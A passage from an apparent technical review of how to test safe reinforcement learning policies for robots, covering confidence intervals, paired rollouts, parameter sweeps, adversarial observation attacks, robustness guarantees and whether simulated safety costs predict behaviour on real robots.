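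Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging. That suits game scores, where a few extreme results can dominate the average, but in a safety test the worst quarter may contain the policies a designer needs to know about.

### Intervals for costs and percentages

For the mean cost of n policies, a 95% interval is

mean ± t s / √n,

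where s is the standard deviation of the policies' average costs and t is 2.78 for five seeds. For example, five policies with average costs of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 have a mean of 80 and an interval from about 60 to 99.6. With a budget of 100, the method only just passes.

The shaded bands in the published cost curves are much narrower than a 95% interval. Queeney and Benosman shade half a standard error on each side of the mean, which in this example would give a band from 76.5 to 83.5. With five seeds, a 95% interval is about 5.6 times as wide as that band. It is about 2.8 times as wide as the bands of Queeney and colleagues, which extend one standard error on each side.

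For a percentage of independent trials, the Wilson interval is a common choice. With a measured share p̂ and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists results for ten trials. Eight successes in ten give an interval of 49% to 94% for the success rate, and ten successes give 72% to 100%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task when drawing conclusions about single tasks. For a success rate near 50%, increasing the number of episodes from 10 to 100 reduces the margin of error from about 30 percentage points to 10.

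Real-robot studies often fall well short of this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that the most common number of trials per condition was ten. Even twenty trials are too few to statistically distinguish two methods that differ by 20 points. The survey contrasts this with a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs each policy 50 times per task and condition on hardware and 200 times in simulation.

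These intervals all describe an average or an overall rate. Someone who will train and use a single policy may care more about how much policies differ. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for this purpose. These are designed to cover a stated share of individual policies, such as 90%, and do not shrink to a point as the number of runs grows.

### Giving every policy the same luck

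Chen and colleagues paired their test episodes so that no policy got easier starting positions. The general technique, known as common random numbers, has four steps:

1. Use separate random number generators for the agent and the environment.
2. Make a list of episode seeds, each of which fixes the starting state and any random disturbances.
3. Run every policy on the same list in each environment.
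4. Subtract the costs episode by episode, then average the differences.

Separate generators matter because networks of different sizes use different amounts of random numbers when training begins. Patterson and colleagues point out that, with one shared generator, two agents with the same seed can then start in different states.

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) pairs episodes in a navigation task by using the same starting pose, goal and obstacles under every setting, and compares collisions over 200 pairs. Pairing helps more when two policies respond similarly to the same episode. If each policy's cost has a standard deviation of 30 and the two costs have a correlation of 0.8, ten paired rollouts estimate the difference in mean cost with a standard error of 6.0, compared with 13.4 for ten unpaired rollouts of each policy.

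Pairing removes only the randomness in the rollouts. The two policies still come from separate training runs, so a comparison of methods needs as many training seeds as before. Pairing may also be inexact. *WorldToken* (2026) reports evaluating each of 50 policies three times with identical episodes and seeds. A typical policy's success rate still varied by 1.4 points, and the least repeatable policy's varied by 4.1.

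### More rollouts where the cost is close to the budget

Ten rollouts are plenty for a policy with a cost of 30 or 300 and too few for one with a cost of 95. With a standard deviation of 30 between rollouts and a 5% error rate, an 80% chance of showing that a policy is within a budget of 100 takes about 7 rollouts if its true cost is 70, 56 if it is 90, and 220 if it is 95. Researchers could distribute their rollouts accordingly:

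1. Run ten rollouts in every environment.
2. Calculate an interval for each policy's expected cost.
3. Where the interval includes the budget, add rollouts up to a limit set in advance.
4. Report each case as safe, unsafe or undecided.

Stopping as soon as an ordinary confidence interval excludes the budget would cause too many errors, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level raise the error rate to about 14%. Sequential tests adjust for the repeated checks. According to *Physical AI*, one such test for robot policies needed up to 32% fewer trials than the alternatives and was equally reliable. That test compares success rates, but *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to other measures, so its version is better suited to costs.

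## What can a sweep of simulated environments miss?

A sweep is a good way to measure how one physical change affects safety. Running a fixed policy with pole lengths from 0.75 to 1.25, and nothing else changed, shows how its cost varies with length and roughly where it goes over budget. Running a second method at the same lengths shows which one stays within budget with longer poles. With enough seeds and rollouts, these results are reliable for that simulator and that parameter. They are much weaker evidence about a robot with both a long pole and a weak motor, a floor that becomes slippery halfway through an episode, or a person who tampers with the sensors.

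### When several things change at once

Old robots tend to have several problems at once, such as worn joints, weak motors and slow commands. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With seven parameters and nine values for each, including the normal one, a sweep that changes one parameter at a time needs 1 + 7 × 8 = 57 environments. A full grid needs 9⁷ = 4,782,969 environments. At ten episodes of 1,000 steps per environment, the full grid takes about 48 billion simulator steps. A simulator that runs a million steps per second would need about 13 hours to test one policy and two weeks to test 25. The smaller sweep takes 570,000 steps, fewer than one training run takes in the experiments by Queeney and Benosman.

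Two changes can break a policy that tolerates either one alone, even if their effects only add up. For example, a cart moving towards its limit at 1.5 metres per second might start to brake 20 cm away, decelerating at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, plus v times any delay in the command.

| Change | Stopping distance | Stays inside the limit? |
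|---|---|---|
| None | 14 cm | Yes |
| Motor 20% weaker | 18 cm | Yes |
| Commands 30 milliseconds late | 19 cm | Yes |
| Both | 22 cm | No |

Both changes use up the same 20 cm margin, so a sweep that tests them separately finds no failure.

Chen and colleagues tested combinations of changes, using settings they had adapted from two real-robot projects. On Hopper, they combined six changes: mass, friction, delay, motor strength, random errors in the motor torques and occasional pushes of 119 newtons. On Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object, they combined seven, including the object's mass, the sensor noise and the position of the goal. They tested the strongest robust algorithm that learns by interacting with the simulator and the strongest that learns from stored data. Both fell below half their nominal score, and the full combination did more harm than any one group of changes.

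These results do not show that the changes made each other worse, since delay and changes to the dynamics were each enough to halve the score on Hopper. Delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a one-legged robot that receives its balancing commands late falls over. Changes to the dynamics reduced it by even more.

The tests also measured only performance, and neither algorithm trained with a limit on unsafe behavior, so the low scores do not show how often either one acted unsafely.

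A drone experiment comes closer to a safety test because the researchers counted crashes. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) simulated a four-rotor drone carrying a weight on a cable. In their harder test, the weight and the cable length were twice their normal maximums, and the random forces on the drone could be twice as strong. PPO crashed in 40% of episodes, PPO with domain randomization in 12%, and their own method, RAPO, in none. Under normal conditions, the three methods followed the intended path almost equally well, with average errors between 7.5 and 7.8 cm.

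The crash figures are less precise than they look. The paper bases them on 20 episodes, but 12% of 20 is not a whole number, so some figures must come from a different number of episodes. Even 20 episodes without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate of up to 14%. The changes were also all applied at once, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the crashes.

Researchers can test combinations without running the full grid. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides standard grids over one, two or three parameters. With nine values per parameter, a three-parameter grid has 729 environments. Another option is an orthogonal array, a design from statistics. For seven parameters with nine values each, 81 environments are enough to include every pair of values for every two parameters exactly once, 24 more than changing one parameter at a time. But most of these environments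 change nearly all the parameters at once, so when a policy fails in one, researchers need further tests to find out why. The array may also miss a failure that occurs only when three parameters take particular values.

### Does a method do best on the change it was built for?

Testing each method only on the kind of change it was designed to handle could miss its main strengths and weaknesses. Chen and colleagues compared robust methods under 44 settings that each changed one thing, such as the observations or the motor commands. Among methods that learn by interaction, DR-SAC, which trains with varied physics, did best under changed dynamics and also under delays, which were not part of its training. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that alters its observations, did best when the observations changed and also when the motor commands did. Among methods that learn from stored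 data, the best method depended on the type of change.

Chen and colleagues conclude that what a method was designed to withstand does not reliably predict where it performs best. Other differences between the methods may explain some of the unexpected results. ATLA-SA-PPO has a memory of 100 steps, which could help it recognise a lasting fault, and it trained for about five million steps, compared with one million for DR-SAC. Nearly all of these settings use Hopper, so the ranking could differ on another robot. The scores again measure performance rather than cost, so an engineer who expects both sensor errors and weak motors still needs to test a policy's cost under each.

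### Changes during an episode

In most sweeps, the physics stays the same from the start of an episode to the end. This can hide failures that occur only when the physics changes partway through. For example, a wheeled robot might have to stop within 60 cm:

| Floor | Speed before braking | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry throughout | 2.0 m/s | 4 m/s² | 50 cm |
| Wet throughout | 1.2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 36 cm |
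| Dry, then wet when braking starts | 2.0 m/s | 2 m/s² | 100 cm |

On a wet floor the wheels slip, so the robot never goes fast enough to need a long stopping distance. It passes on a fully wet or fully dry floor, but fails on a mixed floor when it builds up speed on the dry part and brakes on the wet part. Adding more friction values to the sweep would not reveal this failure, because no single value produces both high speed and weak braking.

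*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) describes tests in which the physics changes within a 1,000-step episode. The parameters start at random values, then change along a linear, exponential, logarithmic or cosine curve, or randomly at every step. The random changes could be 100 times as large as those allowed in training. Agents trained with gradually changing physics did better than the comparison methods in all five environments under cosine, exponential and logarithmic changes, and in four of the five under linear and random changes. The comparison measures task performance, but the same schedules would work with a safety budget.

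Chen and colleagues include a similar test for Hopper, where motor strength moves up and down between 80% and 120% of normal every 500 steps. A sweep with fixed strengths of 80%, 100% and 120% covers the same range but not the transitions. Those transitions may be the hardest part for a policy that has learned to rely on strong motors early in an episode.

### Between the tested values

A policy that is safe at two neighbouring pole lengths is usually, but not always, safe between them. The cart-pole policy might get one pole up in two swings, while a slightly heavier pole needs a third swing that takes the cart outside its range. With an even heavier pole, the policy might move differently and stay inside. The cost would then rise and fall between two tested values.

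Kim and Sreenath found a smaller irregularity of this kind in a simulated walker. They varied its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal in steps of 0.1. The walker trained with RAPO did better at 0.5 times normal inertia than at 0.6, although 0.5 is further from normal. They attribute such effects to the extra weight RAPO gives difficult conditions during training.

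Researchers can rule out a hidden failure if they know how steep the cost curve can be. Suppose the cost changes by at most K for each unit of the parameter. Between two tested values a distance h apart, with costs J₁ and J₂, the cost cannot exceed

(J₁ + J₂ + Kh) / 2.

Suppose a sweep measures costs of 80 and 84 at pole lengths of 1.00 and 1.05, and let K be the most the cost can change per unit of length. If K is 400, the cost between those lengths can't exceed 92, which is within a budget of 100. If K is 1,000, the limit is 107, so the sweep could miss a failure. In practice K is hard to find for a walking robot, since a foot that slips instead of gripping can change the rest of the episode.

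Tested values can also be redundant. In the walker simulation, raising friction above its nominal value did not change the frictional force, so the tests at 1.1 to 1.5 all repeated the nominal test. If a policy were safe in the nominal test, these five of the eleven friction values would count as extra successes in its percentage of safe results.

### Searching for failures

In a fixed sweep, researchers choose all the environments before they see any results. A search uses each result to decide what to test next. A simple version for a safety budget would work like this:

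1. Run the policy in a few very different environments and record its cost.
2. Choose new environments close to those with the highest costs, plus a few elsewhere.
3. Repeat until the cost goes over budget or the computing time runs out.
4. Run any apparent failure again with new episodes.

A sweep can easily miss rare failures. If a policy fails in 0.1% of the possible settings, 57 tests at random settings have about a 94% chance of missing every failure. A search can follow rising safety costs towards a failure, but it has little to follow when the unsafe region is small and the settings around it have low costs.

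*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with a search for failures, using a simulated humanoid and a driving task. Random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computation as the agent had used in training. The search found catastrophic failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. Because good agents failed too rarely to provide much guidance, the researchers first learned where related but less robust agents failed, then concentrated on similar situations. They corrected the estimated failure rate to account for oversampling dangerous cases. Like random testing, a fixed grid can miss rare failures because it doesn't use early results to choose later tests.

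A search can also choose disturbances during an episode. Gu and colleagues gave a large language model a description of the task, the robot's current state and its reward, and let the model replace what the robot observed. On Ant, a four-legged robot, this reduced PPO's performance more than random errors drawn from the same range of sizes did. Attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500 steps. Testing with random noise can therefore overstate how robust a policy is to errors of the same size chosen to do harm.

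Search results are harder to use for comparing methods, because a search can miss failures that exist. If each search targets one policy's weak points, the two methods are also tested in different environments. Running both methods in every environment where a search found a failure gives them the same test, but if most of those failures came from one method, that method will look worse.

### Attacks on what a safe agent observes

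An attack that makes an ordinary agent perform badly may not make a safe agent unsafe. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) altered the observations of safe agents in two ways, one intended to maximize the cost and the other to maximize the reward. The second attack was also effective at making agents unsafe, and it was harder to notice because the agents kept earning a high reward.

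The definition of the CMDP explains why. An agent with false observations in effect runs a different policy π'. If the original policy π* has the highest reward of all policies within the budget, then

J_r(π') > J_r(π*) implies J_c(π') > B.

Any attack that raises the reward above that of the best safe policy must push the agent over budget. Real agents are not optimal, so an attack could sometimes raise an agent's reward without making it unsafe. But an agent close to the best safe policy can gain little more reward without going over budget.

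Liu and colleagues also trained agents against these attacks. Attacking an agent while it learns can be dangerous outside a simulator, so their follow-up, *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (2023), describes a method that trains agents on data collected without attacks.

Later benchmarks have tested safe agents mostly under other disturbances. Gu and colleagues disturbed a walker's actions and cost signal during training. CRPO soon got worse, while PCRPO, a related method, was more robust and even performed better with some disturbance than with none. Because the errors were random, the results are weak evidence of how a finished policy would handle a deliberate attack. The drawer test by Chen and colleagues changes fourteen settings that affect the physics, the arm's controller and the delay, but not the robot's readings. SPiDR-PPO stayed within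 budget in 84% of episodes, but this is no evidence of how it would handle false observations.

One of the attacks on Hopper in RobustRLlib alters the readings by searching for the observation, within a small distance of the true one, that changes the policy's action the most. This is a sensible way to test stability, but the largest change in action is not necessarily the most dangerous. A cart that brakes much too early changes its action a lot but remains safe, while one that brakes slightly too late may leave its range.

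### Is a longer pole covered by the guarantee?

Some robust methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it applies only to the dynamics in their uncertainty set. For Optimal Transport Perturbations, Queeney and colleagues limited the changes at each step to an average of 2% and capped the change in each reading at 4%. But their tests changed the length of the pole by up to 25%.

A rough calculation shows that most of those poles lie outside the set. For a light pole, the change in its rate of turn during one step is nearly inversely proportional to its length. At length 1.25, the rate changes by 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the normal amount, a difference of 20%. At length 0.75, the difference is 33%. The difference stays within 4% only for lengths between about 0.96 and 1.04, which is around a sixth of the tested range.

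The designer could enlarge the set. The distance that Queeney and colleagues use averages the squared changes over all the readings, of which the cart-pole has five. If only the rate of turn were different, including the shortest pole would require a limit of

√(0.33² / 5) ≈ 0.15,

or 15% instead of 2%, and a much higher cap. But the set would then also include every other change of that size, such as a cart that brakes far too weakly at each step. A policy that guards against all of these would probably earn much less reward, if a safe policy existed at all.

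Although training considered only a small set of environments, the policies stayed within budget in 87% of test cases. This is probably because small changes do a lot of harm when each one pushes in the worst direction, so a policy that prepares for them keeps a larger margin, which also helps with a longer pole. This is an experimental finding, though, and the theorem does not predict how large a change the extra margin will cover. Queeney and colleagues do not expect their policies to remain safe in every test case, because training considers only a specific set of environments.

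Even inside the set, the guarantee may not hold for the trained policy, because neural networks estimate the worst next states and the future costs, and either estimate can be wrong. A failure at a pole length of 1.02 would therefore suggest that training had not found a policy that satisfies the robust constraint, but it would not disprove the theorem.

Other uncertainty sets exclude even a slightly longer pole when the simulator is deterministic. Kim and Sreenath define theirs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an outcome that had zero probability under the original. In a deterministic simulator, each action leads to exactly one next state, and lengthening the pole changes that state. The divergence is then infinite, so even a pole 1% longer lies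 outside a set of any finite size.

Kim and Sreenath get around this by training with a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. The set then contains dynamics that give more weight to the harmful simulators, but it still cannot give weight to conditions that none of the simulators could produce. In their walker test, the normal range runs from 0.8 to 1.2 times the usual values, so RAPO's good results at 0.5 and 1.5 are again experimental evidence and do not follow from the guarantee. Optimal transport avoids infinite divergence because it measures how far the next state has moved.

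### Does passing a sweep show worst-case safety?

A sweep cannot replace a guarantee either. If all the tested dynamics p₁, …, p_n belong to the uncertainty set P, then

max J_c(π, p_i) ≤ sup J_c(π, p), over all p in P.

If any tested cost is above the budget, then, barring sampling error, the policy is not safe throughout P. But even if every tested cost is within the budget, the worst cost in P could be above it.

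The difference can be large because most robust methods use rectangular uncertainty sets, which let the dynamics change at every step. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that keeping parameters fixed within each episode is a weaker test. Their drone test partly addresses this by applying random forces at every step, but these are unlikely to be the worst possible forces.

Zouitine and colleagues point out that the worst fixed dynamics and the worst changing dynamics give the same result when the set of possible dynamics is rectangular, but that most real situations, including the tasks in RRLS, do not meet this condition. A policy could therefore fail a test in which a leg's mass changes at every step and still work adequately with every leg that an engineer might install.

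Researchers could test the guarantee more directly by altering each next state within the same limits the method uses in training. This is possible in a simulator, since Chen and colleagues already add small random errors to Hopper's state at every step. Replacing the random errors with ones chosen to raise the cost would check the set that the theorem covers. A sweep over pole length would still help check the changes an engineer expects.

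### Why simple sweeps are still useful

Fixed sweeps make comparisons fair. Zouitine and colleagues provide standard grids because scores can vary with the random seed, the starting state and the choice of test environments. Everyone who uses the same grid at least tests in the same environments, and can calculate the average and worst results across them.

Testing each method against the adversary it trained with can be misleading, as experiments by Zouitine and colleagues show. They tested two robust methods, RARL and NR-MDP, this way, and NR-MDP had the higher average score on four of the five robots. On the fixed grids, RARL had the higher average worst-case score on all five. RARL's adversary pushes parts of the robot's body, while NR-MDP's interferes with the robot's actions, so the two methods had faced different tests. Zouitine and colleagues warn against using the adversary scores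 to rank them.

The results of a simple sweep are also easier to act on. If a policy exceeds its safety budget at a pole length of 1.12, an engineer can measure the real pole, or add that length to training and rerun the test. A failure that an adversary produces with a thousand carefully chosen pushes is much harder to turn into a maintenance rule.

Whether a sweep is enough depends on the claim that researchers want to make.

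| Claim about a policy in the simulator | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| It stays within budget for pole lengths from 0.9 to 1.1, with everything else normal | Sweep over pole length |
| It stays within budget for longer than another policy as the pole grows | The same sweep for both policies |
| It tolerates a long pole and a weak motor together | Grid over both parameters |
| It tolerates a floor that becomes wet during an episode | Episodes in which friction changes |
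| No disturbance of a given size can push it over budget | A search can disprove this; establishing it requires a proof |

A sweep of 20 lengths takes little compute and is probably enough to support the first claim if the costs stay well below the budget and change smoothly with length. It would not support the claim that the policy is "robust to changed dynamics", because that also covers weak motors, delayed commands and wet floors.

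## Do simulated tests predict safety on real robots?

Tests with a longer pole or a weaker motor still run in a simulator, so any real behaviour the simulator leaves out is missing from every test. One example is gear backlash, in which the motor of a worn joint turns through a small gap before the arm moves when the joint reverses direction. A simulator without backlash may have settings for friction and damping, but no value of either makes the arm stay still at the start of a command and then follow the rest normally. The tests also leave out tyre slip and speed-sensor lag if the simulator has no setting for them.

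As and colleagues tested whether more variation in training can make up for physics missing from the training model. They trained a simulated race car with a model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it in a simulator that includes them. Domain randomization normally varied the throttle setting, which controls how fast the car can drive, between 0.4 and 0.6. Even when they widened the range to 0.1–0.9, the car exceeded its cost budget in the more detailed simulator. They tested only one parameter on one task, and they accept that a wider range may improve safety elsewhere.

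### How far can the real cost exceed the simulated one?

As and colleagues prove a limit for any fixed policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × average mismatch.

Both costs are expected discounted totals. The mismatch is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real machine reach after the same action in the same state. If braking slows a cart to 1.42 metres per second in the simulator and 1.43 in reality, the mismatch at that step is 0.01. When the next state is random, the distance is the optimal transport cost between the two distributions. The average covers the states and actions that the policy reaches in the simulators.

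L measures how sharply future cost depends on the state. If L is 10, an extra 0.1 metres per second can raise the discounted future cost by as much as 1. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ / (1 − γ) is 99, which reflects small errors adding up over roughly a hundred steps.

| L | Average mismatch | Most that the real cost can exceed the simulated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
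| 10 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

These values are illustrative and do not come from a real robot. In the middle row, the possible error takes up nearly all of a discounted budget of 10 (about 100 violations per episode). The policy would need a simulated cost of at most 0.1 (about one violation per episode) to guarantee that it meets that budget on the real robot.

An example from the same paper shows that this upper bound can be exact. An agent chooses one action, then stays forever in either a costly state or a cost-free one. Only the costly state earns reward. In every simulator, the riskier action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and the safer action with probability 0.5. On the real machine, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the riskier action has a discounted cost of 59.4 in simulation and 69.3 in reality.

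If the budget is 59.4, the agent chooses the tempting action, passes in every simulator and fails on the real machine, where only the cautious action is safe. Adding more simulators with the same error would not change this result. In this example, L is 100 and the average mismatch is 0.001, so the bound allows an excess of 9.9, which equals the difference between the two costs.

A designer can measure the simulated cost before deployment, but not the mismatch or L, because the mismatch depends on the unknown real dynamics and L describes future costs under them. L may also be infinite when the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a limit, since moving a cart across the limit changes its current cost by 1, however small the move. The proof assumes a finite L, so it fits a cost that rises gradually near the limit better than the 0-or-1 costs in most of these benchmarks.

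SPiDR replaces the unknown term with a penalty for disagreement between its randomized simulators. This penalty can cover the real mismatch, As and colleagues show, if the real machine is close to the mixture of simulators and other conditions hold. Simulators that all omit tyre slip could agree closely and all be wrong. Models learned from data have the same weakness. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, notes that one common kind of model gives overconfident error estimates when its chosen formulas do not fit the true dynamics.

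In six simulated tasks, the penalty was larger than the gap between training and test costs, though barely so on the walking humanoid. This supports using the penalty as a substitute for the unknown term, but those checks used another simulator in place of a real robot.

Data from the real robot can reduce the unknown part. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* gives a similar bound for a policy that estimates the robot's hidden properties during use. The real cost is at most the budget plus L times the average error in that estimate. The extra term shrinks to zero as the estimate becomes accurate, but the robot has to operate before then.

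### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues also ran their policies on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. These tests are the most direct evidence here on whether safety carries over from a simulator, because the researchers measured a safety cost both in simulation and on the robots.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive to a fixed goal | Follow changing commands to move and turn |
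| Cost | Kinetic energy when hitting any of three obstacles, plus 1 for each step outside the arena | 1 for each step with any joint in the outer 25% of its range |
| Policies per method | 5 | 5 |
| Trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Compared with SPiDR | Domain randomization, with the normal budget and with tighter ones | Domain randomization; RAMU |

The joint limit matters because the Go1's legs can hit each other when they move too far, which can damage the robot or make it fall. The researchers chose this constraint partly because the robot measures its joint positions reliably. They gave every Go1 policy the same sequences of commands.

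Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both. The paper graphs the hardware costs but doesn't give the values. The result on the Go1 was the same when the researchers replaced the learning algorithm, SAC, with PPO.

SPiDR's caution did not make it worse at the tasks. On the car, it earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot.

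A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget and hope that the margin covers the difference. On the car, this lowered the real cost but not enough, even with a training budget of zero, which the learning algorithm could not meet during training. A smaller budget also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is larger where the simulators differ more.

RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it was trained in a single nominal simulator, and suggest combining it with domain randomization.

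Whether the simulated results held on hardware depends on which simulated test one looks at.

| Methods | Simulated result | Hardware result |
|---|---|---|
| SPiDR and domain randomization | Both within budget in the training simulators | Only SPiDR within budget, on both robots |
| SPiDR and domain randomization | Only SPiDR within budget in the race-car simulator with tyre forces | Only SPiDR within budget on the real car |
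| SPiDR and RAMU | About equal on the Real-World RL Suite | SPiDR completed every Go1 trial; RAMU mostly fell |

A method that was unsafe on both robots would have passed a test in the training simulators. Testing with physics missing from training correctly predicted the result on the car, which is good evidence for using changed simulators. The last row is a looser comparison, because the suite's simulated quadruped is a different robot with a different task. Still, an engineer who chose RAMU for a Go1 because of its scores on the suite would have got worse results than expected.

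SPiDR had no failures, but with only five policies per method, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The large difference between SPiDR and domain randomization is more convincing evidence.

The researchers also tuned SPiDR on the robots. They recommend starting with a large penalty weight, testing the policy on the real system, and lowering the weight until the real cost is close to the budget. On the car they tested weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and found that 45 kept the car within budget while it still performed well. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the starting weight is large enough, and that later trials only improve performance. But choosing that starting weight requires knowing how accurate the simulator is, and the tuned results come from the same robots used for tuning.

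Both experiments moved a policy from a simulator to one real machine, but neither deliberately changed the machine, for example by adding a load or weakening a motor. The results therefore do not show whether testing a range of motor strengths in simulation predicts how weak a real robot's ageing motors can get before the robot exceeds its safety limit.

### Marking the real robot on the scale

Measurements from hardware can at least show how severe a simulated test is. In RobustRLlib's battery-insertion task, Chen and colleagues placed the delay and command error logged on the real robot at the second of four severity levels. A policy that fails at the first level will probably have trouble on the robot as it is now. One that passes at the third should tolerate some increase in delay or error.

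Simulated tests with arbitrary disturbance ranges do not show whether an agent would be safe on a real robot. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) adjusted the disturbances to a simulated cart-pole by hand until the agents failed, so the disturbances that caused failure have no known relation to those a real cart would face. The study also did not evaluate constraint satisfaction.

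Calibration is especially useful because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In the battery task, the strongest blur cut the policy's performance to about a third of normal. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. The policy also kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity. Without measuring these effects, a designer could easily devote most of the tests to changes that hardly matter.

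Testing with a single measured delay can miss safety violations, because delays vary from one command to the next and a rare, long delay may cause the violation. Suppose a robot's typical delay is 83 milliseconds, but one command in a hundred is delayed by 200 milliseconds. At 60 commands a second, the longer delay would occur about every 1.7 seconds, but a test at a constant 83 milliseconds would never include it. Engineers could instead replay the robot's logged delays in the simulator, which would preserve their sizes and order.

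### Do simulated and real scores agree?

Several recent studies ran the same policies in simulation and on real robots and compared the scores. They mostly test robot arms that move objects, and they use three measures:

- Pearson correlation, r, is 1 when the real scores lie on a rising straight line against the simulated ones.
- Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks.
- Mean maximum rank violation takes each policy, finds the largest real difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, and averages these differences. It is 0 when the simulator gets every pair in the right order.

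*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains why the third measure is useful. Ranking two policies with nearly equal real success rates in the wrong order is a small mistake, but Spearman correlation doesn't account for the size of the difference.

Simulated and real results often agree closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.989 between its simulator and a real-world leaderboard for eight policies, and finds that testing in more varied scenes and tasks improves the correlation. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports r = 0.91 on three tasks. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports a strong correlation across six pairs of real and simulated environments, with 20 real rollouts per policy in each.

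Some of these figures are based on little data. *DREAM* (2026) reports r = 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, with only three policies. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give a correlation of at least 0.98, positive or negative, about 13% of the time. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its rankings with real-world results on one task with three policies, and notes that simulated scenes are hard to recreate accurately in the real world.

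Pooling tasks can also raise the correlation between simulated and real scores. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. If one task is easier than another both in simulation and in reality, the pooled scores will correlate even when the simulated scores do not distinguish between the methods. *H2RBench* therefore also reports rank violations within tasks.

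All of these correlations concern task success or a similar performance score, and none concerns the cost of violating a constraint. A high correlation is also the wrong test for a safety budget. Suppose a simulator underestimates every policy's cost by 30, and the budget is 100:

| Policy | Simulated cost | Real cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | In both |
| B | 80 | 110 | Only in simulation |
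| C | 90 | 120 | Only in simulation |
| D | 130 | 160 | In neither |

The correlation between simulated and real results is exactly 1, and the simulator ranks all four policies correctly, but two of the three policies that pass in simulation are unsafe on the real robot. This simulator therefore works very well for choosing the safest of the four policies but poorly for deciding whether a policy is safe enough.

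Such biases occur in success rates. Simulated success in *DREAM* was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, while scores in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly higher in simulation than in reality. Lowering the simulated budget to 70 would correct a constant bias of 30 in cost, but the bias can differ between methods. In the six simulated tasks of As and colleagues, domain randomization underestimated the test cost more than SPiDR did, so no single correction would suit both.

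*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind, does look at unsafe behaviour. Its simulator is a video-generating model that predicts what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after each movement. More than 1,600 real trials with eight policies and five tasks confirmed that the model ranks policies well, although its predicted success rates were too low. The ranking also remained fairly accurate when the researchers changed the background or added unfamiliar objects.

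The team then generated scenes with hazards, such as a sharp knife or a person near the robot, combined with ambiguous instructions. They looked for unsafe behaviour in the predicted videos and reproduced examples of it on the real robot. These results strongly support searching for failures in simulation, since staging many such scenes with real hazards could hurt someone. They do not show how often a policy that behaves safely in the videos would be unsafe in reality.

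That missing rate determines how strongly a simulated pass indicates that a policy is safe on the real robot. Suppose half of all candidate policies are safe on the real robot, and the simulator passes 95% of the safe ones and 40% of the unsafe ones. A policy that passes then has about a 70% chance of being safe, and one that fails has about a 92% chance of being unsafe. With these invented rates, the simulator is more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them for deployment. To estimate the true rates, researchers would have to measure costs for many policies in simulation and on hardware, including some they expect to be unsafe. Cheap robots, soft obstacles and conservative limits would make such a study practical.

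### Using real data without running the new policy

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to an individual policy on a particular machine. Their method, Dejavu, checks each new policy with real data from an older policy already known to be safe, so the new policy does not have to control the machine during the check.

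The method reweights the old policy's episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions:

expected cost of the new policy = E[Σ_t γ^t w_t c_t],

where w_t is the product, up to step t, of the new policy's probability for each action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the only difference is at one moment, when the old policy brakes hard half the time and the new one brakes hard 80% of the time. Episodes with hard braking cost 50 on average from then on, and the others cost 150. The weights are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the estimate for the new policy is

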